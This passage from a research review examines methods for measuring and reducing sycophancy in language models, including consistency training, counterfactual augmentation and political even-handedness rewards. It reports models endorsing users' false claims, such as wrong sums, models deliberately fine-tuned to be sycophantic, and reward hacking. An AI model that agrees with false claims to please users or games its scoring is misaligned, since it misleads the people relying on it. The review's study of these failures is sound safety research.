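In a *request to argue for a view*, the view is part of the instruction, whether or not the user holds it. If a user requests an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, OpenAI asks the assistant to write one. When a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the approved response argues against the user's opinion. A model trained to ignore every view in a prompt would fail at both tasks.

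### The case for broad invariance

These distinctions require a model to recognise what kind of request it has received and how much the user knows. One reason to prefer a simpler rule is that users can't easily tell when a model gets these wrong. A response may look reasonable to the person reading it, and only a comparison with the response to a different opinion would show that it depended on theirs. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about personal advice, where people often have no outside source to check and tend to accept confirmation of what they already believe.

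Pres and colleagues add that it is often easier to check that two responses agree than to specify the right response to either prompt. They also expect a consistent model to be more predictable and easier to audit. But they accept that consistency may reduce performance on tasks where sensitivity to context helps, and they leave open the question of when it becomes harmful rigidity. They propose removing specific inconsistencies rather than making models consistent in every respect.

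Politics is a natural place to try this, because a developer can ask for equal treatment without deciding which side is right. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built 50 pairs of topics from opposing sides of US politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They asked models to write for and against each topic, then had a judge model score the responses. To measure *sentiment consistency*, the judge compared the two responses in a pair, looking for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as selective caveats or uneven demands for proof. To measure *helpfulness consistency*, it rated how directly and fully each response did what the prompt asked.

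A model can appear fair in two opposite ways, and the two scores help detect them. A model that hedges on everything treats both sides alike but helps neither, while one that adopts the slant of every prompt is helpful but writes differently about each side. The helpfulness score averages single responses, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as one that half-helps both.

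Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. For the rest, they first generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning response on each topic, and a judge placed the model's response on a five-point scale between them. The reward was

*r*<sub>balance</sub> × *r*<sub>helpful</sub>,

where the first factor was highest at the midpoint. Because the factors multiply, a perfectly balanced refusal earned nothing.

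Qwen's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the frontier models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Phan and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing, which reduces the risk that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that one judge model scores highly. Qwen also improved from 82% to 98% on a public test from Anthropic, which gives a model paired requests from opposing sides and checks that it helps with both or declines both.

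Prompting was less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's published system prompt, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

These results support equal treatment of opposing topics. They are only indirect evidence about users' opinions, because the experiment varied the topic and never posed the same question from users with different views. Phan and colleagues suggest extending the method to sycophancy by using a sycophantic response and a contrarian one as the two ends of the scale. That could work for contested questions. But when the user is mistaken about a factual question, the contrarian response is correct, so a response midway between the two would be partly wrong.

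The midpoint is also debatable on political questions. If the generated left-leaning response is more extreme than the right-leaning one, the model learns a skewed midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position.

### The case against broad invariance

Researchers may be labelling useful adaptation as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how studies measure sycophancy and identified five main approaches. A common one adds a description of the user to the prompt, such as their age, job and university, and checks whether the answer moves towards views that such a person might hold. They warn that this can confuse sycophancy with personalization. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. They recommend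 more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers haven't tested this.

The objection matters less for factual questions than for tone and personal advice. If sycophancy means changing an answer more than the evidence warrants, a developer can measure it on factual questions without asking how the response feels. On open-ended requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found that models offered emotional validation in 72% of responses, against 22% for people answering online. But people on a public forum may not be the right standard for responding to someone in distress. Cheng and colleagues say that the value of such behaviour depends heavily on context, and they do not specify an ideal.

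Another objection comes from *pluralism*, the view that an assistant should serve people with different values instead of imposing one set on everyone. Pres and colleagues accept this objection and express it as a consistency condition. Users who share values should get responses that agree with each other and respect those values, while groups whose values conflict should get different responses. Pres and colleagues require the values to come from the user's own statement or consent, and rule out inferring them from protected attributes such as race.

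This condition conflicts with invariance whenever an opinion also reveals a value. Someone who says "I'm against gun control" takes a side in a dispute and also shows how they weigh liberty against safety. A pluralist might want the response to reflect that weighting, while a developer who wants equal treatment would not. OpenAI resolves the conflict by making objectivity a default that users and developers can override. A user can ask for a response from their own point of view, but mentioning an opinion doesn't count as asking.

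Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested how personal information about a user affects models' responses in different settings. They wrote 500 user profiles with randomly chosen demographic and personality traits. Nine models answered each prompt with and without a profile, and a judge model compared the two responses. The prompts included personal questions from Reddit and debates in which the model had argued for a position and the user replied that they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

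The table shows how often the judge rated the personalised response higher, averaged over the nine models, with 50% meaning no difference. The debate row covers only openness to the user's position, but Kelley and Riedl report that profiles also increased *affective alignment* (their term for changes of manner such as validation and hedging) in debates.

| Setting | Emotional validation | Hedging or deference | Acceptance of the user's framing or position |
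|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement of the user's conduct | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Debate | – | – | 70.4% |

When given a user's profile, models were warmer and less direct in both advice and moral judgements. They also challenged the user's framing more often in advice, but accepted it about as often as before in moral judgements. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the model's role, suggesting that an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, whereas a peer uses them to maintain the relationship.

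The debate result is a clear failure of invariance, because a person's age or education is very weak evidence of whether, say, biofuel is sustainable. In a check on one model, Qwen3 235B, adding neutral, impersonal text had no significant effect, but after a user disagreed, adding only a list of demographic details made the model more open in 83.5% of comparisons. These percentages count how often one response seemed more open than the other, so they don't show how much the model's openness changed.

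The favourable result for advice is less certain. Because the traits were random, a model that attributed a problem to the user's supposed personality may have challenged the framing without improving the advice. The settings also differed in their questions and measures, not just the model's role, so the experiment doesn't show that the role caused the different results.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which one copy of Qwen3 235B kept challenging another. The defending model abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on. Giving it a profile of its opponent made no significant difference. It abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger built its rebuttals around invented personal experience, or argued for an immediate preference that conflicted with the user's long-term goal.

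When a user rebuts an answer with personal experience, the effect of the personal framing is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence. A first-hand account of a failed diet is a reason to change advice about dieting, but a weaker reason to change one's view of a public health policy. A fair test would need pairs of equally personal rebuttals in which only one includes experience relevant to the question.

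## Can training on examples with altered opinions remove the effect?

A developer who knows the correct answers can try to remove the effect of users' opinions by changing the training data. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds edited copies of training examples, each with its correct label, so that an unwanted feature stops predicting the label. Researchers first tried the method in text classification, with mixed results. Applied to users' opinions, it has taught large models to reject obvious falsehoods that a user endorses but has had a smaller effect on questions without a correct answer.

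### Two kinds of edit

Suppose the user in a training example asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and believes the answer is Yes. A developer can edit the question or the opinion.

| Version | Question | User's opinion | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | Yes | No |
| Edited question | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | Yes |
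| Edited opinion | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | No |

When an edit to the question flips the label and the opinion stays the same, the model learns that the city matters. It learns to ignore the opinion from examples where only the opinion changes and the label stays the same. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes label-flipping edits as a remedy for models that react too little to meaningful changes, and label-preserving edits as a remedy for models that react too much to irrelevant ones. A model that changes its answer about Sydney because of an unsupported opinion is reacting too much, so opinion training edits the opinion.

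Changing the opinion is also easier than editing the text to flip its label. An opinion is often a single sentence that a program can replace. To flip a label, a writer has to work out what determines it, which in ordinary text could be many things.

### The record in text classification

The method became popular through edits that flip an example's label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd-workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it.

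Models trained only on the original reviews learned shortcuts. One small neural network was 79.3% accurate on original reviews but only 55.7% on rewritten ones. Simple classifiers treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The workers kept such words when they rewrote the reviews, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either.

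Kaushik and colleagues also compared two training sets of 3,400 reviews by training BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on each. One set contained only original reviews, and the other was half original and half rewritten. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Test set | Original reviews only | Original and rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
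| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Augmentation cost BERT a little accuracy on the original kind of review and improved it on text from other sources.

The gains didn't carry over to *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on either 8,300 sentence pairs from the augmented set Kaushik's team had collected for this task or 8,300 ordinary pairs. The augmented set gave no advantage over the ordinary one on text from new sources. It contained only about 70% as many distinct phrases of two to four words, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original.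 On test sentences with an irrelevant negation added, models trained on the augmented set did worse even than models trained on just the 1,700 unedited pairs it was built from.

Joshi and He attributed these failures to the limited variety of the edits. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn that only verbs matter and overlook a change from "two children" to "three children". They proved a version of this for a simple linear model. That model learns to ignore spurious features when the edits change every feature that determines the label. If the edits leave some of those features unchanged, the unchanged ones look spurious too, and the model can perform worse than it would with no augmentation.

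They found the same pattern in RoBERTa. After training on edits that only inserted words, it was 79.3% accurate on new edits of that kind, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On edits that added or removed a negation, it was 55.0% accurate, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. When the training set included all kinds of edit, augmentation helped on text from new sources only if the set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

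These results are several years old and come from models far smaller than current assistants. Later work has been somewhat more favourable. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) applied a new training algorithm to Kaushik's inference data and raised BERT's accuracy on text from new sources from 63.5% to 64.7%. *CATfOOD* (2023) used language models to write more varied edits for a question-answering task, and RoBERTa then beat all the baselines on five of six datasets from other domains. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) improved classifiers with edits that a language model had revised several times, but they tested the classifiers on the same kinds of text used in training. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used counterfactual augmentation to fine-tune large language models.

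### A closer precedent

In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) studied edits that keep the label, as opinion training does. They wanted to predict a patient's condition from hospital notes without relying on the writing style of the doctor or nurse, because different staff tend to see different conditions. Their ideal training set would contain every note as each staff member would have written it.

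In the notation used here for opinions, a model *f* trained on such data minimises

(1/*NK*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>u</sub> ℓ(*f*(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *u*), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is one of *N* questions, *u* is one of *K* possible opinions, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss for a wrong or uncertain answer. Each question appears with every opinion and always has the same label. The formula never compares the model's answers to two opinions. A model becomes invariant only by being right in both cases, so the method promises nothing on questions that the model can't answer.

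Feder's team had to estimate how another person would have written a note, which they did by comparing similar patients whose notes had different authors. On notes from a different source, their method raised precision by more than seven percentage points and recall by more than eight over ordinary training. It also beat invariant risk minimization and group distributionally robust optimization.

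In a second experiment, they selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. When the correlation no longer held, ordinary training reached 64% accuracy and their method reached 75%. Simply adding more examples written by a language model gave 62%, so the gain came from editing the right feature rather than from having more data. Opinion training has an advantage here because a developer can replace a stated opinion exactly, without estimating what the edited text would look like.

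### Random opinions about known claims

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of edit to users' opinions in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They used Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had 8 to 540 billion parameters and were already trained to follow instructions.

They first turned labelled examples from 17 public classification datasets into claims. If a dataset labelled the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, the true claim was that the sentence "is positive sentiment" and the false claim was that it "is not positive sentiment".

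The researchers then put each claim into a fixed template. The user gives a name, an age and a university, says they are a professor with a PhD in linguistics, and agrees or disagrees with the claim. The prompt ends by asking whether the model agrees. The researchers chose the user's opinion at random, while the correct answer depended only on the claim. They didn't need to include each claim with both opinions, because drawing one at random gives the same loss on average. A model that always sided with the user would be right half the time, and it could do better only by judging the claim.

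The researchers then took 100,000 of these prompts, removed the text about the user and asked each model about the claim alone. If a model answered wrongly, they dropped the prompt from that model's training set. They mixed the remaining prompts with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one, so that the model would keep its other abilities, and fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

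One test used survey questions with no correct answer, on politics, philosophy and language research. After training, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often, depending on the model. The training reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the earlier instruction tuning had raised agreement with the user by 26.0% on average, and the new training lowered it by 8.8%, about a third as much.

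The results were much stronger on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, the models usually agreed too. After training, these three models rejected nearly all the sums whether or not the user agreed with them, although the training data contained no mathematics. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 percentage points, no more than they did after further instruction tuning.

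The test on sums has a serious gap because every sum was false. A model that had learned to disagree with any sum, or with any user who endorsed one, would also have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them even when the prompt contained no opinion. The result therefore shows that harmful-cue following fell, but the test couldn't measure any loss of helpful-cue following.

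### Why the filter matters

If a model can't classify a claim as true or false, the correct label and the user's opinion are both effectively random to it. Judging the claim and copying the user each succeed half of the time, so training on the example doesn't favor judging. The model may instead learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion.

The experiments support this explanation for larger models. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums after training on unfiltered data, but rejected almost all of them when the researchers first removed every claim it misjudged from the training data.

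The smallest model agreed with every false sum after training, with or without filtering. It had judged the original claims only slightly better than chance, so it probably guessed correctly on many of the claims that passed its filter. Because one correct answer to a two-option question is weak evidence of knowledge, a stricter filter could test the model on each claim several times in different wordings, though this would leave fewer examples and favour easy ones.

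### Altered opinions without training

A developer can also use altered opinions to measure the effect, or to counter it in the prompt, without changing the model. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did both. They added a short remark to each question that suggested one answer or its opposite, such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". Their score compares how often a model gives a chosen answer, such as Yes, under the two suggestions:

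*S* = log<sub>10</sub>[P(Yes | user suggests Yes) / P(Yes | user suggests No)],

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid division by zero. If a model says Yes 60% of the time after the first suggestion and 30% after the second, *S* is log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.30. A score of zero means that the suggestion made no overall difference, and a negative score means that the model moved away from the user.

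The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it works on debates and moral judgements, which Wei's method can't use for training. But its value depends on which answer the researcher chooses to count. In the same example, counting No gives log<sub>10</sub>(70/40) ≈ 0.24. The score also compares totals across many questions, so it can be zero even if suggestions push the model towards the user on some questions and away on others.

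Across six models and three datasets, most scores were positive, and they tended to rise as the user sounded more certain. Bhalla and Gligorić then tried two prompts on debate questions. One, which told the model not to be sycophantic, helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout follow suggestions more.

The other prompt included ten worked examples and asked the model to reason in five steps, including what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero. At the highest level of certainty, Llama scored 0.06, but Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 and Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37. The examples may have encouraged overcorrection, because the first step contradicts the user in all ten, even though the final answer agrees with the user in five. The comparison also doesn't show that imagining the opposite opinion caused the improvement, because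 the simpler prompt had no worked examples and allowed only a one-word answer.

The researchers also checked whether a model using the five-step prompt would still respond to evidence, which Wei's experiments did not test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said Yes to 42–43% of questions when the user suggested Yes without evidence. The share rose to 57–59% when the prompt included evidence for Yes and fell to 28–32% when it included evidence for No. However, the check covered only one model and 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet had written the evidence itself. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest fine-tuning models on pairs of opposite suggestions, but they leave this to future work.

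### What the training data imply about users

Wei's method requires a model that can already answer most of the questions correctly. It also requires correct labels, unlike training on the model's own clean answers. The need for labels limits the training to questions with a settled answer, but much of the harm from sycophancy occurs in advice and feedback, where there is no settled answer.

The fixed template is another weakness. Wei and colleagues saw the largest improvements on the false sums and the survey about language research, whose prompts most resembled the template, and smaller ones on philosophy and politics, where users revealed their views in other ways. After more than 1,000 training steps, agreement with users on the survey questions also began to increase. Joshi and He's results suggest varying the edits, which here means varying both how users express their opinions and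 whether they agree.

The more basic problem is that training on random opinions teaches the model that users' opinions carry no information. In Wei's training data, every user claims to be a professor of linguistics but is right about claims in "the field of Linguistics" only half the time. Ignoring the professor is therefore correct on this data, but it would be a mistake with a real professor who is right 90% of the time.

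The theory behind the method has the same limitation. Feder and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the best classifier on balanced data also has the best worst-case accuracy when the link between the unwanted feature and the label can change in any way. For opinions, the worst case includes users who are nearly always wrong. Preparing for such users is sensible if a developer knows nothing about who will use the model, but it ignores useful information in users' opinions if most users are well informed.

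## Can a model be trained to match its own answer without the opinion?

Wei and colleagues needed the correct answer to every training question. *Consistency training* removes this requirement by training the model to match its own response to the same question asked without an opinion. If a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia when the prompt contains no opinion, the developer trains it to give the same answer to a user who says it is Sydney.

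In the notation used for altered opinions, the developer minimises

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(*f*(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *u*<sub>i</sub>), *f*<sub>0</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub>, ∅)),

where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the model before this training and ∅ is the empty opinion. The only important change is that *f*<sub>0</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub>, ∅) replaces the correct answer *y*<sub>i</sub>. Training therefore preserves the model's mistakes too. If the model answers "Sydney" to the clean prompt, it learns to keep that answer when a user correctly objects.

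### Copying the clean response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT). They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

1. Give the model a clean multiple-choice question and record its response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
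2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, picked at random from the options.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the cued question.

The suggestion is random, so it is sometimes correct. If users in the training data were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid the suggested answer instead of ignoring the suggestion.

The researchers used 10,000 of these pairs, half with written reasoning. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses so that it wouldn't forget how to follow instructions. They also had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied its position.

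For most cues, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. The test questions came from datasets not used in training. They also trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without cues, to show how much of any change came from extra training alone.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
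|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's own turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

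BCT cut the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the other eight cues by 37%. Training on a single wording instead of a variety cut the average effect of the other cues by only 20%.

BCT did not change the effect of order. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no cue text for the model to learn to ignore. BCT also did not make the model's answers more stable when the researchers reworded the question itself. The model had learned to discount certain kinds of text in a prompt, which is narrower than learning to be consistent.

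The small improvement on arguments is harder to judge. Every argument in the test supported a wrong answer, so a model that dismissed all arguments would have scored perfectly. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model assessed the arguments, as an assistant should, or ignored them.

Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model fell to 61.1%, so matching cued prompts to clean ones did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake. Someone who asks for an exact copy of a sentence wants its errors left in, but a model that has learned to disregard users' errors may correct them.

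### Matching the model's internal state

A developer can also apply the consistency requirement inside the model. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model computes a vector that later layers use. *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains the model to compute nearly the same vectors for the cued prompt as it originally did for the clean one. The loss is

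average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*<sub>θ,*l*,*t*</sub>(cued) − *h*<sub>θ₀,*l*,*t*</sub>(clean)‖²,

where *h*<sub>θ,*l*,*t*</sub> is the vector at layer *l* and token *t* in the model being trained, and θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters.

The average covers only the *shared suffix*, the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. If the cued prompt is "I'm fairly sure it's B. Which planet is largest? (A) Jupiter (B) Mars", the shared suffix starts at "Which planet is largest?". The opinion's tokens are left out because they have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Tokens before an opinion need no correction because these models process tokens from left to right, so an opinion can affect only what follows it. Irpan and colleagues also found that matching every position made training unstable. A drawback of using only the shared suffix is that, when the opinion comes last, the suffix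 may contain little more than the formatting that ends the user's message.

Before training a model, the researchers checked whether matching internal states would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean prompt and copied the vectors from that run over those for the cued prompt, at every layer and every prompt token. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the vectors at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

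The 86% is close to the best one could expect. Gemma got 39% of the clean questions wrong, and each question had three wrong options, so a model unaffected by the user's suggestion would still pick a randomly suggested wrong option about 13% of the time. ACT itself brought the model to 64%, achieving about two-fifths of the improvement from copying the vectors.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, proposed matching attention instead. When an attention head processes a token, it assigns weights that sum to one to the tokens it can draw information from. *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) penalises differences between these weights on the cued and clean prompts, for every head and every token that the prompts share. It measures the differences with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical.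 The aim is to stop the opinion from drawing attention away from the question.

Two other methods use the model's own attempts at the cued prompt. The table lists all five methods by what each is meant to keep unchanged when a developer adds an opinion.

| Method | What should stay the same | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The whole written response | Internal state |
| ACT | Internal state on the shared suffix | The response, except through the internal state |
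| AttCT | Each head's attention on shared tokens | What the model does with the information |
| On-policy consistency training (OPCT) | The probability of each token the model writes | Internal state |
| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model gives the suggested answer | Reasoning, tone and explanation |

A model can satisfy all these objectives by ignoring the cue, as Gupta and colleagues point out for four of the methods. None of these objectives rewards a model for accepting a suggestion because the user is likely to be right.

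### How well do these methods work?

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model from 2025. They ran Gemini without step-by-step reasoning. They trained on the same question sets as Chua and colleagues, with users who always preferred a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

They also tried two alternatives, DPO with the clean response preferred over the cued one, and ordinary fine-tuning on stale data, which were responses GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier experiment. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

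| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT and ACT improved every Gemma model by 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini improved by only 3.2 points with BCT, and its gain with ACT was within the margin of error. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, but by the same calculation as for Gemma 2 2B, a fully invariant Gemini would have avoided the suggestion about 97% of the time. BCT therefore removed roughly 30% of the suggestion's effect.

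DPO worked best on the smallest model and made Gemini worse than it was before training. One possible reason is that Gemini usually gave a good response to the cued prompt too. In those cases, DPO trains the model to make one good response less probable than another, and the difference between them may have nothing to do with the user's opinion.

The target should come from the model itself, because training on stale data lowered Gemini's accuracy on clean MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, as if the model had learned to answer like its weaker predecessor. With fresh responses, BCT lowered accuracy only to 89.1% and ACT to 87.8%. On the Gemma models, BCT left accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to 1.8 points. Fresh responses also reflect the developer's current guidelines, whereas an old dataset may teach a policy the developer has since abandoned.

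BCT and ACT seem to produce similar behaviour in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely raised the probability of the clean response. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and AttCT shifted the model's internal state in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different direction.

The best method depends on the setup. Gautam and colleagues found that, averaged over five open models, AttCT left about 2% of the original effect on one set of new questions. ACT did best on another, leaving 3%, and AttCT clearly outperformed BCT. But no method improved results on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, so success on multiple-choice questions with an inserted suggestion may not carry over to other tests.

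### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT uses responses recorded before training starts, so the model never gets feedback on what it would now say to the cued prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads models to memorise the surface of the training examples. In their alternative, OPCT, the model being trained (the *student*) writes new responses to the cued prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model (the *teacher*) sees only the clean prompt and calculates how probable each token of the student's response would have been. For token *y*<sub>t</sub>, the difference is

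δ<sub>t</sub> = log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens, cued prompt) − log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens, clean prompt).

Training makes tokens with a positive difference less likely and tokens with a negative difference more likely. Suppose the user favours B. The student gives B a probability of 60% and D 30%, while the teacher gives B 10% and D 80%. If the student answers B, the difference is ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79, so B becomes less likely. If it answers D, the difference is ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ −0.98, so D becomes more likely.

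Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. The models would have made some of these choices without the user's suggestion. With those subtracted, OPCT removed 76–85% of the suggestion's effect and BCT removed 36–72%, depending on the model.

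OPCT also did less damage to other abilities. BCT lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while OPCT kept the scores within about seven points of the original. Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues saw much smaller losses from BCT, so the large losses may be specific to this model or training setup.

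OPCT used more computation than BCT, which may explain part of its advantage. It generated four new responses to every cued prompt, whereas BCT used one recorded response per question. The OPCT runs took about 48 hours in total, and the BCT runs took about two and a half.

The suggested answer was also wrong in every training and test example, so the model's clean response always differed from the suggestion on questions it could answer. A model could do well on such a test by learning to rule out the user's answer. Chua and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut by choosing suggestions at random. The training set in the comparison of BCT, ACT and DPO had the same flaw.

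### When the model's own answers are the problem

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave them 108 models. They then applied seven methods that train a model on its own outputs or internal states.

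The sycophantic models were trained on examples in which a user works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether the result is right. In every example, the user was right and the model confirmed it. After training, the models also confirmed wrong results, such as a user's belief that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

Sycophancy fell in only 25% of the 174 runs on these models. The share was 10% for ACT, 35% for BCT and between 12% and 42% for the other five methods. On average, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. The result for BCT is uncertain, because 7 successes in 20 runs is not reliably different from an even split. By contrast, *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell in all 20 ACT runs and 19 of the 20 BCT runs.

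Of the seven methods, only BCT and ACT vary the user's opinion. The others use the model's own output in different ways:

- *Self-confidence* keeps the response to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* generates responses by different sampling procedures and lets a separate ranking model pick one.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps a response if the model gives the same answer in another format.
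- *Self-refinement* has the model improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* adds the model's own score to its response.

Results for these five say little about invariance to opinions, since none of them compares a cued prompt with a clean one.

Africa and Mani proved that if higher-scoring responses are at least as likely to show a behaviour as lower-scoring ones, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses can't make the behaviour less common and will usually make it more common. If higher-scoring responses are less likely to show it, choosing this way has the opposite effect.

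For example, suppose a model endorses a mistaken user's claim in 40% of its responses. Half of its responses score high and half score low, and it endorses the claim in 60% of the high-scoring half and 20% of the low-scoring half. The developer samples three responses and trains on the one with the highest score. All three score low with probability 1/8, so the chosen response endorses the claim with probability

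7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Selection has raised the rate of endorsing the claim from 40% to 55%, although nobody asked for agreement. If the two halves' endorsement rates were swapped, the overall rate would fall to 25%, and if they were equal, it would stay at 40%.

In most cases Africa and Mani measured, a response's score had little to do with whether the model misbehaved. They therefore attribute most of the changes to the overall difference between the training responses and the model's usual output. Sycophancy may be a partial exception. It changed by only −0.7 points after training on a single response per prompt, with no selection or revision, but rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. The proposition can't explain the increases under BCT and ACT, which don't select among responses.

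BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues but increased it here, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. An ordinary assistant usually gives a sound response to a clean prompt, so copying that response spreads good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models had learned to confirm users' answers, and this often showed up even in responses to clean prompts.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a request to calculate a divisor contains no opinion to agree with. The model may have been repeating confirming phrases it had learned. Africa and Mani did find that sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise.

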